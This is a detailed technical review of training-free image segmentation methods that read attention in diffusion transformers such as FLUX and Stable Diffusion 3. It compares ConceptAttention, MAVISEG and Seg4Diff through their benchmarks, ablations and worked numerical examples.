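In its own tests on the other three benchmarks, *Seg4Diff* used prompts that name only the classes present in each image, and scored 49.0 on Pascal-Context, 34.2 on ADE20K and 26.5 on Cityscapes. Chakraborty and colleagues report similar scores for it of 48.4, 35.0 and 26.0. If Seg4Diff had to choose from all 150 ADE20K classes in their test, instead of the few in each image, its score should have fallen, but it rose slightly. TextSpan's 32.4 on ADE20K is also surprisingly high, since CorrCLIP, a CLIP-based method built for segmentation, scores 28.8 there when it chooses from all the class names.

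One explanation is that Chakraborty and colleagues gave Seg4Diff, and perhaps the CLIP methods, only the names of the classes present in each image. This is an inference from the results, and their description of the protocol mentions no such exception. If it is right, and only ConceptAttention had to use the whole vocabulary, the difference in class lists partly explains its large deficit on ADE20K. Cityscapes results would be less affected because a typical street scene contains many of the 19 classes.

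An outside model can also supply the object names. Meng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Training-Free Diffusion Segmentors Scale with the Generative Power*, combine FLUX's attention weights, automatically choosing how much each head and layer counts. Their method, GoCA, scores 70.7 on VOC, 48.1 on COCO-Object and 29.3 on ADE20K, compared with 57.4, 33.2 and 24.6 for refined ConceptAttention. Even a plain average of the weights over all layers scores 55.7, 43.3 and 24.5. But Meng and colleagues use GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, instead of an object detector to adapt the prompts to the images. GPT-4o does some of the recognition, so these scores don't show that the weights contain better information than the attention outputs. Meng and colleagues also caution that differences in prompt design make published scores less comparable.

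### Typical errors and the patch grid

ConceptAttention's masks tend to fail in recognisable ways. Chakraborty and colleagues describe hollow interiors, where the map gives confident scores near an object's boundary but uncertain ones in the middle, so the mask of a cow may have holes in its flank. They also find bleeding edges, where one object's label spreads into its neighbour. In a third kind of error, the map locates a horse correctly but scores it as a cow, because the vectors for the two words are similar. Helbling and colleagues also show a mask that omits the part of a dog between its ears and its body.

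The coarse grid also makes the outlines of thin objects less accurate. Chakraborty and colleagues resize every image to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, which gives a grid of 64 × 64 patches. In the original image, one patch covers about 8 × 6 pixels on VOC but 32 × 16 on Cityscapes, whose images are much larger. The method gives each patch a single label, then enlarges the result to full size.

A vertical pole in a Cityscapes frame might be 16 pixels wide. If it falls inside one column of patches, the best possible mask labels the whole 32-pixel column as pole, giving an IoU of 16/32, or 50%. If the pole straddles two columns equally, labelling both gives 16/64, or 25%, and labelling only one gives 8/40, or 20%. Improving the scores cannot raise these limits, which apply equally to Seg4Diff and to any refinement that keeps the grid.

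### Three refinements

MAVISEG adds three steps before the final choice of labels, without changing the generator or the original scores. It needs only a score for each pair of patch and concept and a vector for each patch, so it works with both ConceptAttention and Seg4Diff.

The first step averages over noise levels. Chakraborty and colleagues run FLUX-schnell with four denoising steps and collect the scores and patch vectors at three of them, leaving out the extremes, where the latent is mostly noise or the signal has nearly collapsed. In a test of the complete procedure on VOC, the three levels individually gave an mIoU of 54.8, 56.2 and 53.4, and averaging over all three levels gave 57.4.

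The second step adds visual prototypes. ConceptAttention starts from the word "horse", which contains no direct information about what horses look like. To get some, MAVISEG runs ConceptAttention on 300 unlabelled photographs. In each one it takes the 2% of patches with the highest scores for "horse", about 82 out of 4,096, and averages their vectors over all the photographs. The result is the prototype for "horse". MAVISEG then compares every patch of a new image with the prototypes and adds these scores to the original ones:

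$$\tilde S = g(\bar S)+\lambda\, g(\hat X\,\Pi^{\top}).$$

$\bar S$ contains the averaged original scores, $\hat X$ contains the patch vectors scaled to length one, and $\Pi$ contains the prototypes. The function $g$ puts both sets of scores on a common scale by subtracting the overall mean and dividing by the median gap between a patch's two highest concept scores. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5.

MAVISEG's prototypes include patches from the wrong objects. It has no labels showing which photographs contain a horse, so it takes the top 2% of patches for "horse" even from a picture of an empty street. These patches make the prototypes more alike. When Chakraborty and colleagues took the top 20% instead, the average cosine similarity between prototypes rose from 0.62 to 0.75, and the mIoU fell from 57.4 to 56.3.

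The third step passes scores between similar patches. MAVISEG links each patch to the 60 patches with the most similar vectors, wherever they are in the image, and gives closer matches more weight. It then updates all the scores repeatedly:

$$F^{(t+1)}=\alpha P F^{(t)}+(1-\alpha)\,\tilde S .$$

$P$ contains the normalised link weights, $F$ starts equal to $\tilde S$, and $\alpha$ is 0.9. Suppose an uncertain patch on a dog's flank scores 0.4 for "dog" and 0.6 for "grass", and the weighted average of its linked patches is 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "grass". After one update the patch scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85 for "dog" and 0.15 for "grass", which closes the hole in the mask. MAVISEG runs 30 updates and then mixes 2% of the unpropagated scores back in.

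The links depend on the patches' vectors, not their positions, so they should mostly stay within an object. In a sample of 101 VOC images, Chakraborty and colleagues found that about 72% of the link weight from a class's patches went to patches of the same class, 9.3 times the share expected from the class's size alone. With more links per patch, mIoU rose slightly and mAP fell, because the extra links spread scores over more of each object but also to the wrong objects.

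### What the refinements add and cost

Chakraborty and colleagues tested every combination of the three steps on VOC, with ConceptAttention as the starting point.

| Steps used | mIoU | Pixel accuracy | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 87.7 | 71.1 |
| Propagation | 56.4 | 89.3 | 75.5 |
| Noise levels | 54.4 | 88.3 | 72.1 |
| Prototypes | 51.8 | 87.4 | 73.5 |
| Propagation + noise levels | 57.0 | 89.4 | 75.9 |
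| Propagation + prototypes | 56.2 | 89.3 | 77.3 |
| Noise levels + prototypes | 53.9 | 88.2 | 74.5 |
| All three | 57.4 | 89.6 | 77.7 |

Propagation alone accounts for 3.7 of the 4.7 points gained in mIoU. The prototypes improve mAP in every combination, but on their own they lower mIoU by 0.9 points, and adding them to both other steps together raises it by only 0.4. Adding them to just one of the other steps slightly lowers mIoU. Propagation with noise levels is therefore the only pair that improves on its parts in mIoU, although Chakraborty and colleagues write that every pair does.

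Refinement adds an average of 4.0 points of mIoU to ConceptAttention and 4.5 to Seg4Diff across the six benchmarks. Chakraborty and colleagues compared settings on the same VOC images they used for the final score, which may inflate the VOC result slightly. The same settings also bring gains on the other five benchmarks, which suggests that the effect is small.

The six benchmarks don't support the paper's claim that the gains are largest where the original maps are weakest. ConceptAttention gains most on Pascal-Context (6.0 points), where it already did fairly well, and only 2.4 points on ADE20K, one of its two weakest benchmarks. Results for individual VOC classes suggest that object shape better explains the gains. Trains gain 11.1 points, buses 9.4 and cars 8.7, while bicycles gain only 0.2, chairs gain 1.0 and potted plants lose 0.9. Propagation can fill holes in the large interior of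 a bus, but a bicycle consists almost entirely of edges.

Almost all of the extra time MAVISEG takes per image comes from the additional noise levels. On an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, one pass of ConceptAttention takes 859 milliseconds per image. MAVISEG needs three passes and takes 2,590 milliseconds, of which the prototypes and propagation use only 12. Building the prototypes takes another 900 passes, about 13 minutes, once for each vocabulary. When speed matters, Chakraborty and colleagues recommend using one noise level with both prototypes and propagation, which keeps 74% of the gain in mIoU. But in their results, propagation alone keeps 79%, and it doesn't need a collection of photographs.

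### Stronger segmentation methods

Chakraborty and colleagues report the best mIoU on every benchmark, but only among the training-free methods they tested. Their best result on Cityscapes is 29.8. *Seg4Diff* lists much higher Cityscapes scores for two CLIP-based methods without extra training, ProxyCLIP (42.0) and CorrCLIP (49.9), both of which choose from all the class names. Refined Seg4Diff beats CorrCLIP on ADE20K and Pascal-Context, though an easier protocol may have helped.

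Neither of the main comparisons includes models trained to segment images. Helbling and colleagues left out Segment Anything, a widely used model of this kind, because it was trained on a large dataset. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that methods with a trained segmentation component are more accurate, though they need training on masks or captions.

A small amount of such training makes little difference to a diffusion transformer's scores. In *Seg4Diff*, light fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 3 on 10,000 COCO images with masks raised the score from 34.2 to 35.2 on ADE20K and from 49.0 to 51.2 on Pascal-Context, but lowered it from 26.5 to 26.0 on Cityscapes.

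## Why do attention outputs give better maps than attention weights?

On ImageNet-Segmentation, ConceptAttention scored 11 percentage points higher in mIoU than raw attention maps from the same model. To test whether the attention outputs caused this lead, Helbling and colleagues compared patches with concepts using either queries and keys (the attention weights), value vectors, or attention outputs. They ran each version with and without the final softmax.

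| Vectors compared | Softmax | Accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | no | 66.59 | 49.91 | 73.17 |
| Attention weights | yes | 74.92 | 59.90 | 87.23 |
| Values | no | 45.93 | 29.81 | 65.79 |
| Values | yes | 45.78 | 29.68 | 39.61 |
| Attention outputs | no | 78.75 | 64.95 | 88.39 |
| Attention outputs | yes | 83.07 | 71.04 | 90.45 |

The outputs score higher without the softmax than the weights do with it. The softmax reduces the outputs' lead in mAP, which measures ranking, from 15.2 points to 3.2, and their lead in mIoU from 15.0 to 11.1.

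The value vectors do no better than chance. Flipping a coin for every patch gives an accuracy of 50% on average and, in the earlier example with 20 dog patches out of 100, an mIoU of about 31%. This makes sense because training makes queries and keys comparable, since their dot products set the attention weights, but the model only ever adds values together. Patches and concept tokens also get their values from different matrices, one in the image stream and one in the text stream, so the value of "dog" need not point in the same direction as the value of a dog patch.

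Chakraborty and colleagues describe ConceptAttention as working in the "output (value) space", as if the two were the same. An output is a weighted sum of values, but in this ablation the maps made from outputs and from values differ by 41 points of mIoU.

### What the concept tokens attend to

A second ablation on the same photographs changes what the concept tokens draw on and always compares outputs.

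| Concept tokens attend to | Accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.63 | 35.72 | 70.21 |
| Concepts only | 51.68 | 34.85 | 69.36 |
| Image only | 76.51 | 61.96 | 86.73 |
| Image and concepts | 83.07 | 71.04 | 90.45 |

Most of the score comes from letting the concept tokens attend to the image. Without this, the maps are close to chance, even though the patch outputs are real attention outputs. Letting the concept tokens attend to each other raises mIoU by 9.1 points when they can also attend to the image, but lowers it by 0.9 points when they can't.

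Helbling and colleagues guess that the concepts "repel from each other", which could explain the 9.1-point gain. Another explanation is that the concept tokens may absorb unused attention. Attention weights have to sum to one, so if "car" can only attend to patches, it must spread all its attention over the picture even when there is no car. If it can put 0.8 on its own token, only 0.2 is left for the patches, and the image part of its concept vector shrinks to a fifth. "Car" then tends to score lower everywhere and competes less with the concepts that are in the picture. Testing a variant in which each concept attends to the patches and itself, but not to other concepts, would separate the two explanations. Most of the gain should disappear if it comes from repulsion, but remain if it comes from absorbing unused attention.

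### What an output comparison measures

Helbling and colleagues report the advantage of outputs as an empirical finding and don't derive it, but the definitions of attention show what the comparison computes.

Let $a_{ij}$ be the weight with which patch $i$ draws on token $j$, and $b_{ck}$ the weight with which concept $c$ draws on token $k$. The patch output and the concept vector are

$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad o_c=\sum_k b_{ck}\,v_k .$$

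Here $j$ runs over the patches and the prompt, and $k$ over the patches and the concept tokens. Multiplying out the dot product gives a double sum:

$$o_i\cdot o_c=\sum_j\sum_k a_{ij}\,b_{ck}\,(v_j\cdot v_k).$$

Each term in the sum pairs a token that the patch attends to with one that the concept attends to, and multiplies the similarity of their values by both attention weights. The score is high when the patch and the concept attend to similar content, even in different patches. With 1,024 patches, 512 prompt tokens and five concepts, the sum has about 1.6 million terms for each head. The raw attention map uses only one number, $b_{ci}$, the concept's weight on the patch itself.

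If we keep only the terms that involve image patches, the difference between the two maps fits into one line. Let $b$ be the concept's weights on the patches (the raw map), $A$ the matrix of patch-to-patch attention, and $G$ the matrix of similarities between the patches' values. The output map is then

$$s=A\,G\,b .$$

$G$ spreads the concept's attention to patches with similar value vectors, and $A$ then averages the result over the patches that each patch attends to. The raw map omits both steps. The two maps would be identical if every patch attended only to itself and the value vectors were perpendicular to each other and of length one, because $A$ and $G$ would then have no effect.

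This works only if the comparison comes before the output projection. A dual-stream block uses different projection matrices for patches and concept tokens, so after projection a patch value in the concept vector no longer resembles the same value in a patch output.

### An example with four patches

Suppose an image has four patches. Patches 1 and 2 show a dog and have the value (1, 0), and patches 3 and 4 show grass and have the value (0, 1). The concept token for "dog" attends to the four patches with weights 0.6, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.15. Patch 1 might show the dog's face and patch 2 its back, which matches the query for "dog" poorly.

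The concept vector is 0.7 times the dog value plus 0.3 times the grass value, or (0.7, 0.3). We assume each patch attends with weight 0.45 to each patch of its own kind, including itself, and 0.05 to each patch of the other kind.

| Patch | Shows | Raw weight | Patch output | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 0.60 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.66 |
| 2 | dog | 0.10 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.66 |
| 3 | grass | 0.15 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.34 |
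| 4 | grass | 0.15 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.34 |

The raw weights rank the dog's back below the grass. Thresholding them at their mean marks only patch 1, for an mIoU of 58%. The output scores rank both dog patches highest, and thresholding them at their mean gives a perfect mask. For patch 2, the double sum is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Most of this sum comes from patch 1, which has the same value as patch 2 and gets most of the concept's attention.

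Either of the two extra steps would have been enough on its own in this example. If every patch attended only to itself, the scores would be 0.7 for the dog patches and 0.3 for the grass, because the similar values alone connect patch 2 to patch 1. If all four values were perpendicular, patch-to-patch attention alone would give 0.33 and 0.17. The example therefore can't show which step matters more in a real model.

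Helbling and colleagues call the output maps "significantly sharper" in the published abstract. A sharper map need not be more concentrated. In the example, the output scores span a narrower range than the raw weights (0.34 to 0.66, compared with 0.10 to 0.60), but they follow the outline of the dog.

### Concept vectors and image content

The concept vector in the example contains only patch values. In practice, a concept token also attends to itself and the few other concepts. If the token for "dog" spread its attention evenly over 1,024 patches and five concepts, 99.5% of the weight would fall on the image. Real attention is uneven, however, and *Seg4Diff* found that text tokens in Stable Diffusion 3 attend more to text than to patches. Nobody has published how much of a concept token's attention goes to patches.

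The second ablation gives firmer evidence. The image-only version builds each concept vector entirely from patch values and still scores 61.96, slightly above the 59.90 of the raw attention weights. So the word mainly serves to select a sample of image content, and the map marks every patch whose output resembles that sample.

This explains why value vectors fail to give good maps while attention outputs, which are sums of them, succeed. The value vector for "dog" comes from text and a patch's value vector comes from the image, but the attention outputs for both are built mostly from image patches. Even a word for something absent from the picture gets an output built from patches, so its raw dot products can look like a meaningful map. These dot products measure how closely each patch resembles the word's output, but they don't show whether that resemblance played any part in generating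 the picture.

Because a concept's output vector is a sample of image content, the concept can also score highly on a different object that looks similar. Suppose "dog" attends only to dog patches, so its concept vector is (1, 0), and a cat in the same picture has patches with the value (0.8, 0.6) that attend only to one another. The raw attention weight from "dog" to the cat is zero, but the cat's output score for "dog" is 0.8, compared with 1 for the dog itself. Concept leakage is the term for high scores for one concept on another concept's object.

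Zhang and Zhang measured how similar patch outputs are on 1,272 images that each contain two or three lookalikes, such as a lion, a tiger and a leopard. The average cosine similarity was 0.79 between patches of the same object, 0.67 between patches of different lookalikes, and 0.42 between an object and the background. Comparing outputs should therefore separate a lion from the background much better than from a tiger.

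### Patch-to-patch attention in a real model

In the four-patch example, each patch attends equally to all patches of its own kind. Zhang and Zhang found that real attention between patches is much more local. On a grid of 64 × 64 patches, the average weight falls by a factor of about 250, from 0.0218 between neighbours to 0.000086 between patches more than 16 steps apart.

However, a patch near the centre of this grid has roughly 3,300 patches more than 16 steps away, and at the average weight they would together receive about 28% of its attention. One step of patch-to-patch attention therefore smooths the map mainly over each patch's surroundings but also brings in some information from the rest of the image.

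In this attention, patches of the same object have the most similar patterns. Zhang and Zhang compared the full rows of attention weights for different patches and found an average cosine similarity of 0.22 within an object, 0.05 between lookalikes and 0.01 between object and background. Attention patterns thus separate lookalikes better than outputs do, although they are also less similar than outputs within the same object.

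Results from Zhang and Zhang's own method, AnchorDiff, suggest that the raw weights usually locate the right object but outline it badly, which is the problem that comparing outputs solves in the example. AnchorDiff starts from the single patch to which a concept attends most and spreads a score from there to related patches. That starting patch lay inside the correct object in 89% of cases with Stable Diffusion 3 and 90% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. But using the full map of weights without spreading gave an mIoU of only 34.6 on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 64.1 for the complete method. (This version of mIoU counts only the areas covered by the annotated objects.)

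AnchorDiff links patches by the similarity of their outputs, but only where their attention patterns also agree. Removing the output similarity lowered its score by only 1.1 points, to 63.0, while removing the check on attention patterns lowered it to 7.6. Patch-to-patch attention therefore contains useful information about objects, but ConceptAttention may not benefit from it in the same way, because AnchorDiff spreads its scores over 160 steps. ConceptAttention doesn't use all of this information, because the propagation step in MAVISEG still improved its masks.

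### Position in queries and keys

The double sum may explain why attention outputs give better maps than attention weights, but an alternative explanation is that queries and keys also encode position, which could distort the weights.

FLUX.1 uses rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, but leaves the values unrotated. *Untwisting RoPE* explains that the dot product of a query and a key then depends on the displacement between the two tokens as well as on their content. Text tokens all have position zero, and each image patch's position is its row and column number.

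If a pair of numbers turns by one radian per column, and the query for "dog" and the key of a dog patch both start as (1, 0), their dot product is 1 in column 0, 0.54 in column 1, −0.42 in column 2 and −0.99 in column 3. The same piece of dog therefore gets a different score in each column. Most pairs turn much more slowly, and FLUX.1 leaves some unrotated, so the effect on a complete score is smaller. Comparing attention outputs still depends on these scores, because they set the attention weights, but each output averages unrotated values over many patches.

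Two studies confirm that position matters in FLUX.1, though neither tested saliency maps. *FreeFlux* (2025) altered the rotary encoding in each of the 57 blocks, one at a time, and regenerated each image from the same prompt and starting noise. Some blocks relied more on position and others more on content, with no simple relation to depth. *Phase-Aligned RoPE for Mixed-Resolution Diffusion Transformer* (2025) measured how attention in FLUX.1-dev changes with distance. The rotations alone would produce sharp peaks and troughs along the text axis, but the learned heads smooth them out considerably, so the rotation formula isn't enough to predict how much a raw map is distorted.

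Stable Diffusion allows an indirect test because it adds position information to the patches once, before the first block, and doesn't rotate queries and keys. The next table compares Zhang and Zhang's results for Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and 3.5 (SD3.5) with the original results for FLUX.1.

| Model and test | Weights, mIoU | Outputs, mIoU | Weights, mAP | Outputs, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, ImageNet-Seg. | 59.90 | 71.04 | 87.23 | 90.45 |
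| SD3, ImageNet-Seg. | 67.92 | 68.75 | 86.79 | 85.52 |
| SD3.5, ImageNet-Seg. | 61.97 | 72.04 | 89.37 | 88.48 |
| SD3.5, VOC (one class) | 58.01 | 71.56 | 92.44 | 92.24 |

The table leaves out SD3 on VOC because Zhang and Zhang report the same mIoU and mAP for ConceptAttention there as for SD3.5 on ImageNet-Segmentation, which is probably a copying error.

On ImageNet-Segmentation, attention outputs beat attention weights by 10.1 points of mIoU in SD3.5, almost as much as in FLUX.1. SD3.5 doesn't use rotary encoding, so rotary encoding can't be necessary for a large lead. Position could still contribute in another form, since *Seg4Diff* found strong positional patterns in most layers of SD3. But those patterns appeared in the values as well as the queries and keys, so they would affect the outputs too.

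### Patches that attract every concept

Some patches might attract attention whatever the concept. *Group Relative Attention Guidance for Image Editing* (2025) found that queries and keys in FLUX.1 Kontext, the image-editing version of FLUX.1, contain a large component that is the same for many tokens. It argues that this component makes attention less sensitive to differences in content.

The effect on a map becomes clear if we split each concept's query into a shared part $\bar q$ and an individual part $\Delta q_c$, and each patch's key in the same way:

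$$q_c\cdot k_i=\bar q\cdot\bar k+\Delta q_c\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot\Delta k_i+\Delta q_c\cdot\Delta k_i .$$

Only $\Delta q_c\cdot\Delta k_i$ measures how well concept $c$ matches patch $i$. The term $\bar q\cdot\Delta k_i$ depends only on the patch, so it changes the patch's score by the same amount for every concept.

Suppose a dog patch scores 2 for "dog" and 0 for "sky", while a patch in the corner of the sky scores high for every concept, with 5 for "dog" and 7 for "sky". The raw map for "dog" ranks the corner patch above the dog patch. A softmax across the two concepts depends only on the difference between a patch's two scores, so it gives "dog" 0.88 on the dog patch and 0.12 on the corner patch.

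This fits the first ablation, in which the softmax raised the weights' mAP by 14.1 points and the outputs' by 2.1. Attractive patches may therefore explain much of the difference in ranking without the softmax. They do not explain well the 11.1-point mIoU gap that remains with the softmax, because the softmax already cancels any attraction that is equal for all concepts.

### The direction of normalisation

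That argument assumes that the softmax runs across concepts in both kinds of map. Helbling and colleagues call it "pixelwise", which suggests that it does, but their formula for the raw map, read literally, normalises each word's scores across the patches.

The direction of normalisation matters because a word that spreads its attention over a large object puts less on each patch. Suppose "dog" puts 0.8 of its attention evenly on 20 dog patches, or 0.04 on each, while "ball" puts 0.6 on two ball patches and 0.05 on a dog patch next to them. That dog patch is then labelled "ball", even though the attention from "dog" is correct. Normalising across the concepts at each patch, using the scores before the first softmax, avoids this bias towards small objects.

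The published 14.1-point rise in mAP is easier to explain if "pixelwise" means that the softmax is taken across concepts at each patch. A softmax across patches preserves their order within a single head and block, so it could change mAP only through the later averaging.

*Seg4Diff* provides related evidence from SD3, using maps of how much image patches draw on words. Replacing the raw query-key scores with the weights after the softmax raised its score from 83.2 to 89.0 on VOC and from 55.1 to 61.8 on COCO-Object. In example images, maps of what patches draw from words also covered objects more completely than maps of what words draw from patches, which often showed only parts of them. Helbling and colleagues' baseline uses the second, apparently weaker direction, so part of the outputs' lead may come from the choice of baseline. However, *Seg4Diff* compares the two directions visually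 and states that this isn't a formal proof.

### Heads and layers

Attention outputs also give more influence to heads with longer value vectors, while a plain average of attention weights gives every head the same influence. The model concatenates the heads' outputs, so the dot product between a patch's output and a concept's output is the sum of 24 double sums, one for each head. Doubling the length of a head's value vectors quadruples its contribution, because the length enters through both the patch and the concept.

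Heads with longer value vectors have more influence when attention outputs are compared, which would help if those heads also located objects well. *Seg4Diff* found that in blocks 7 and 8 of SD3, the heads with the longest image value vectors also had the attention weights that segmented best. Scaling the value vectors to the same length in every head before comparing the outputs would show whether this matters for ConceptAttention, but neither *Seg4Diff* nor the ConceptAttention paper includes that test.

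The choice of layers could also favour the outputs, because Helbling and colleagues chose the last ten dual-stream blocks for how good the output maps were there. Attention weights may work better in other blocks, and *Seg4Diff* gets its best maps in SD3 from a single block in the middle of the network. A fair comparison would choose the best blocks separately for each method. Averaging over blocks may also hide large differences between them, since Chakraborty and colleagues found that the quality of output maps in FLUX.1 rises and falls sharply from one late block to the next.

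### What the ablations leave open

The two ablations together test most of the possible pairings between the patch side and the concept side of the comparison.

| Patch side | Concept side | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Value | 29.68 |
| Output | Vector without image content | 34.85 to 35.72 |
| Output | Vector with image content | 61.96 to 71.04 |
| Value | Vector with image content | not tested |

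The middle two rows show that the concept vector needs image content. The last row would test whether patch-to-patch attention also contributes, by replacing each patch's output with its own value. This removes $A$ from the formula but keeps $G$ and $b$. A score near 71 would mean that similar values account for almost all of the lead over raw weights, and a score near 60 would mean that patch-to-patch attention accounts for most of it.

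Concept tokens also carry information from block to block. When Helbling and colleagues blocked the tokens' access to the image, this changed the queries in all later blocks as well as the final vectors, so the drop from 71.04 to 34.85 combines both effects. An experiment could separate them by blocking access only when computing the vector for the comparison, while still updating the tokens normally.

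Both ablations use one model and one dataset of mostly single-object photographs, and neither measures random variation. The Stable Diffusion results suggest the conclusion may not hold for every model. In SD3, outputs beat weights by just 0.8 points of mIoU. In all three Stable Diffusion rows of the earlier table, the weights have a slightly higher mAP, so the outputs' advantage there again comes from turning the scores into a mask.

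The outputs' advantage also depends on the background concepts and the softmax. In Zhang and Zhang's test without either, the outputs scored lower than the raw weights in both SD3 (58.9 versus 67.9) and SD3.5 (58.7 versus 62.0). In FLUX.1, the outputs beat the weights even without a softmax. None of the explanations above accounts for this difference between the models.

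## Can attention weights from selected layers do as well?

The raw attention maps that performed worse than ConceptAttention were averaged over ten blocks and all their heads. *Seg4Diff*, from September 2025, found that attention weights in Stable Diffusion 3 outline objects much better in some layers than in others, and it takes its maps from a single layer. Other researchers have matched ConceptAttention on FLUX using attention weights without selecting layers. It is still unclear whether weights or outputs hold more information about objects, because no published test compares them in the same model using the best layers for each.

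### How Seg4Diff chooses a layer

*Seg4Diff* generates pictures from 50 prompts in DrawBench, a set of test prompts for image generators, and examines each layer (block) of Stable Diffusion 3. It focuses on one of the four parts of the attention matrix, the part in which patches draw on words. This part is about 40 times smaller than the one in which patches draw on other patches, but it receives a disproportionately large share of the patches' attention.

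The size of a word's contribution to a patch is the attention weight times the length of the word's value vector. In layer 9, the value vectors of text tokens are unusually long compared with those of patches, and the difference is even larger when the text average excludes padding tokens. Layer 9 therefore seems to pass a lot of information from text to image, although the lengths don't show whether that information reaches the right patches.

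To see what each layer contributes, *Seg4Diff* blurs the attention weights of one layer at a time and generates the image again. The blur runs along the sequence of text tokens, using a Gaussian kernel five tokens wide with a standard deviation of 9. This standard deviation is so large that the blur almost takes a plain average over five neighbouring tokens. If a patch has a weight of 0.5 on "dog" and none on the two tokens on either side, the blur gives each of the five tokens a weight of about 0.1. The patch's total weight on the text stays the same, but its weights now barely distinguish "dog" from the neighbouring tokens.

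Blurring layer 9 produced pictures that didn't match the prompt, while blurring other layers mostly caused minor changes. *Seg4Diff* also uses the blurred model for steering, by moving the normal prediction further away from the blurred one at each denoising step, which visibly improved the pictures.

Segmentation quality also peaks at layer 9. The layer was chosen partly on VOC, one of the test sets, but the value lengths and the blur indicate the same layer without using any masks. Layer 9 also stands out in Stable Diffusion 3.5, as do layers 12 and 17 of the 19 dual-stream blocks in FLUX.1-dev.

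### From weights to masks

To segment a photograph, Seg4Diff lists the photograph's classes in the prompt, for example "car mountain sky water". It adds noise to the latent and runs the model once, at step 8 of 28. If $t=8/28$ in its mixing formula, the latent is 71% noise, compared with 50% in ConceptAttention.

The score of class $c$ at patch $i$ is the average weight that the patch gives to the tokens of the class name, over all $H$ heads:

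$$M_c(i)=\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{j\in T_c}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}a^{(h)}_{ij}.$$

$T_c$ is the set of tokens in the name. Each patch gets the label of the class with the highest score. If a patch gives 0.02 to "traffic", 0.04 to "light" and 0.01 to "car", "traffic light" scores 0.03 and "car" scores 0.01, so the patch is labeled "traffic light". Seg4Diff can therefore use names longer than one token, which ConceptAttention can't.

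At each patch, the weights for all words come from the same softmax, which avoids a bias towards small objects. Within one head, the softmax can't change which token has the highest score, so the improvement from using weights instead of raw scores must come from averaging over heads and tokens. If a patch attends almost entirely to other patches in one head, that head adds almost nothing to the words' average weights, but its raw scores would count in full.

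Stable Diffusion 3 gave the best results on all five benchmarks. On VOC it scored an mIoU of 89.2, compared with 86.1 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 83.1 for FLUX.1-dev. On COCO-Object the scores were 62.0, 57.8 and 50.6. These scores leave out the background.

The scores for Stable Diffusion 3 might improve with its full set of text encoders. *Seg4Diff* turned off T5 to save memory and used only the two CLIP encoders. *RefAM* (Kukleva, Simsar and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights to find the object that a phrase such as "girl in purple" refers to. In one of its tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5, T5 alone reached an mIoU of 49.7, CLIP alone 46.3, and both together 52.6. The difference may be smaller for plain class names, which have no grammar to interpret.

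Attention weights can divide an image into regions even without a descriptive prompt. When the prompt consists only of padding, different padding tokens in Stable Diffusion 3 attract attention from different objects or parts. *Seg4Diff* merges these maps into regions and matches the regions to the true masks. It scored higher than DiffCut, an earlier method that groups a diffusion model's features, on three of six benchmarks, including ADE20K (44.9 against 42.4), but it scored lower on VOC (54.9 against 62.0). Because the matching step uses the true masks, these scores measure the accuracy of the regions' shapes, not whether the model can name them.

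### What fine-tuning adds

*Seg4Diff* uses light fine-tuning to improve the chosen layer's maps, training only small matrices added to the frozen model. It matches each true mask with the attention map that fits it best and trains the model to make the fit closer, while continuing the usual training on image generation.

Fine-tuning on images from COCO raised the score from 89.2 to 89.8 on VOC and from 62.0 to 62.9 on COCO-Object. Fine-tuning on images from SA-1B, a large collection of masks without class names, hardly changed these two scores and lowered the Cityscapes score from 26.5 to 25.4. The layer therefore seems to have most of its segmentation ability before fine-tuning.

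The fine-tuned model's pictures also matched their prompts slightly better. CLIPScore, which measures this match, rose by 0.02 to 0.21 points from a baseline of 26 to 28. But the COCO-trained model got worse at placing objects relative to one another, scoring 0.230 compared with 0.244 before. The paper does not include a comparison with a model trained on the same images without the mask reward, so the extra images may explain some of the improvement.

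### Why an average over layers can hide a good map

The ten FLUX blocks that Helbling and colleagues average include both layers that stand out in *Seg4Diff*. With 24 heads per block, each head makes up only 1/240 of the average. *Stitch* (2025), a method for controlling where objects appear in generated pictures, uses a single head, which for FLUX is head 20 in block 14. At step 10 of 50, this head's map already shows where the object will be. The best heads in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 were mostly in blocks 10 to 20.

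Heads without any pattern only reduce the contrast of the averaged map, but a small bias shared by many heads can outweigh one good map. Suppose one good map gives a dog patch 0.9 and a background patch 0.1, while nine other maps give every patch 0.5. The averages are 0.54 and 0.46, so thresholding at the mean still gives the right mask. If the nine maps instead give 0.6 to patches along the top edge, a background patch there averages 0.55, which is higher than the dog patch's 0.54.

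Kukleva and colleagues found that attention in the early blocks of Mochi, a video generator, was diffuse, and that leaving out the first 60% of the blocks didn't change the result. Diffuse attention has little effect on this test because the map only needs its highest point to be on the right object. A biased map would be more of a problem, and *Seg4Diff* found strong positional patterns in most layers of Stable Diffusion 3.

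Selecting layers helps in practice. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) found the noisiest maps in very early and later blocks. It uses only the five best blocks, with some smoothing, to mark the part of a picture that an edit may change. Meng and colleagues also got much better masks from FLUX by weighting heads and layers automatically than by taking a plain average.

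*Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* also found "text-to-image" maps more accurate than "image-to-text" maps in most blocks, while *Seg4Diff* prefers what it calls image-to-text maps. The two papers may be using different names for the same maps. In *Seg4Diff*, "image-to-text" means that image patches draw information from words. The editing paper treats text-to-image maps as the counterpart of cross-attention in U-Nets, where patches also draw information from words.

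### Attention spent on nothing in particular

Some words attract or spread attention regardless of their meaning. Kukleva and colleagues found that one to three tokens in a typical phrase spread their attention almost evenly over text and image. Most were stop words such as "a" and "with", but about 10% were colour words. If "red" is one of these tokens, its attention map can't help locate the red car.

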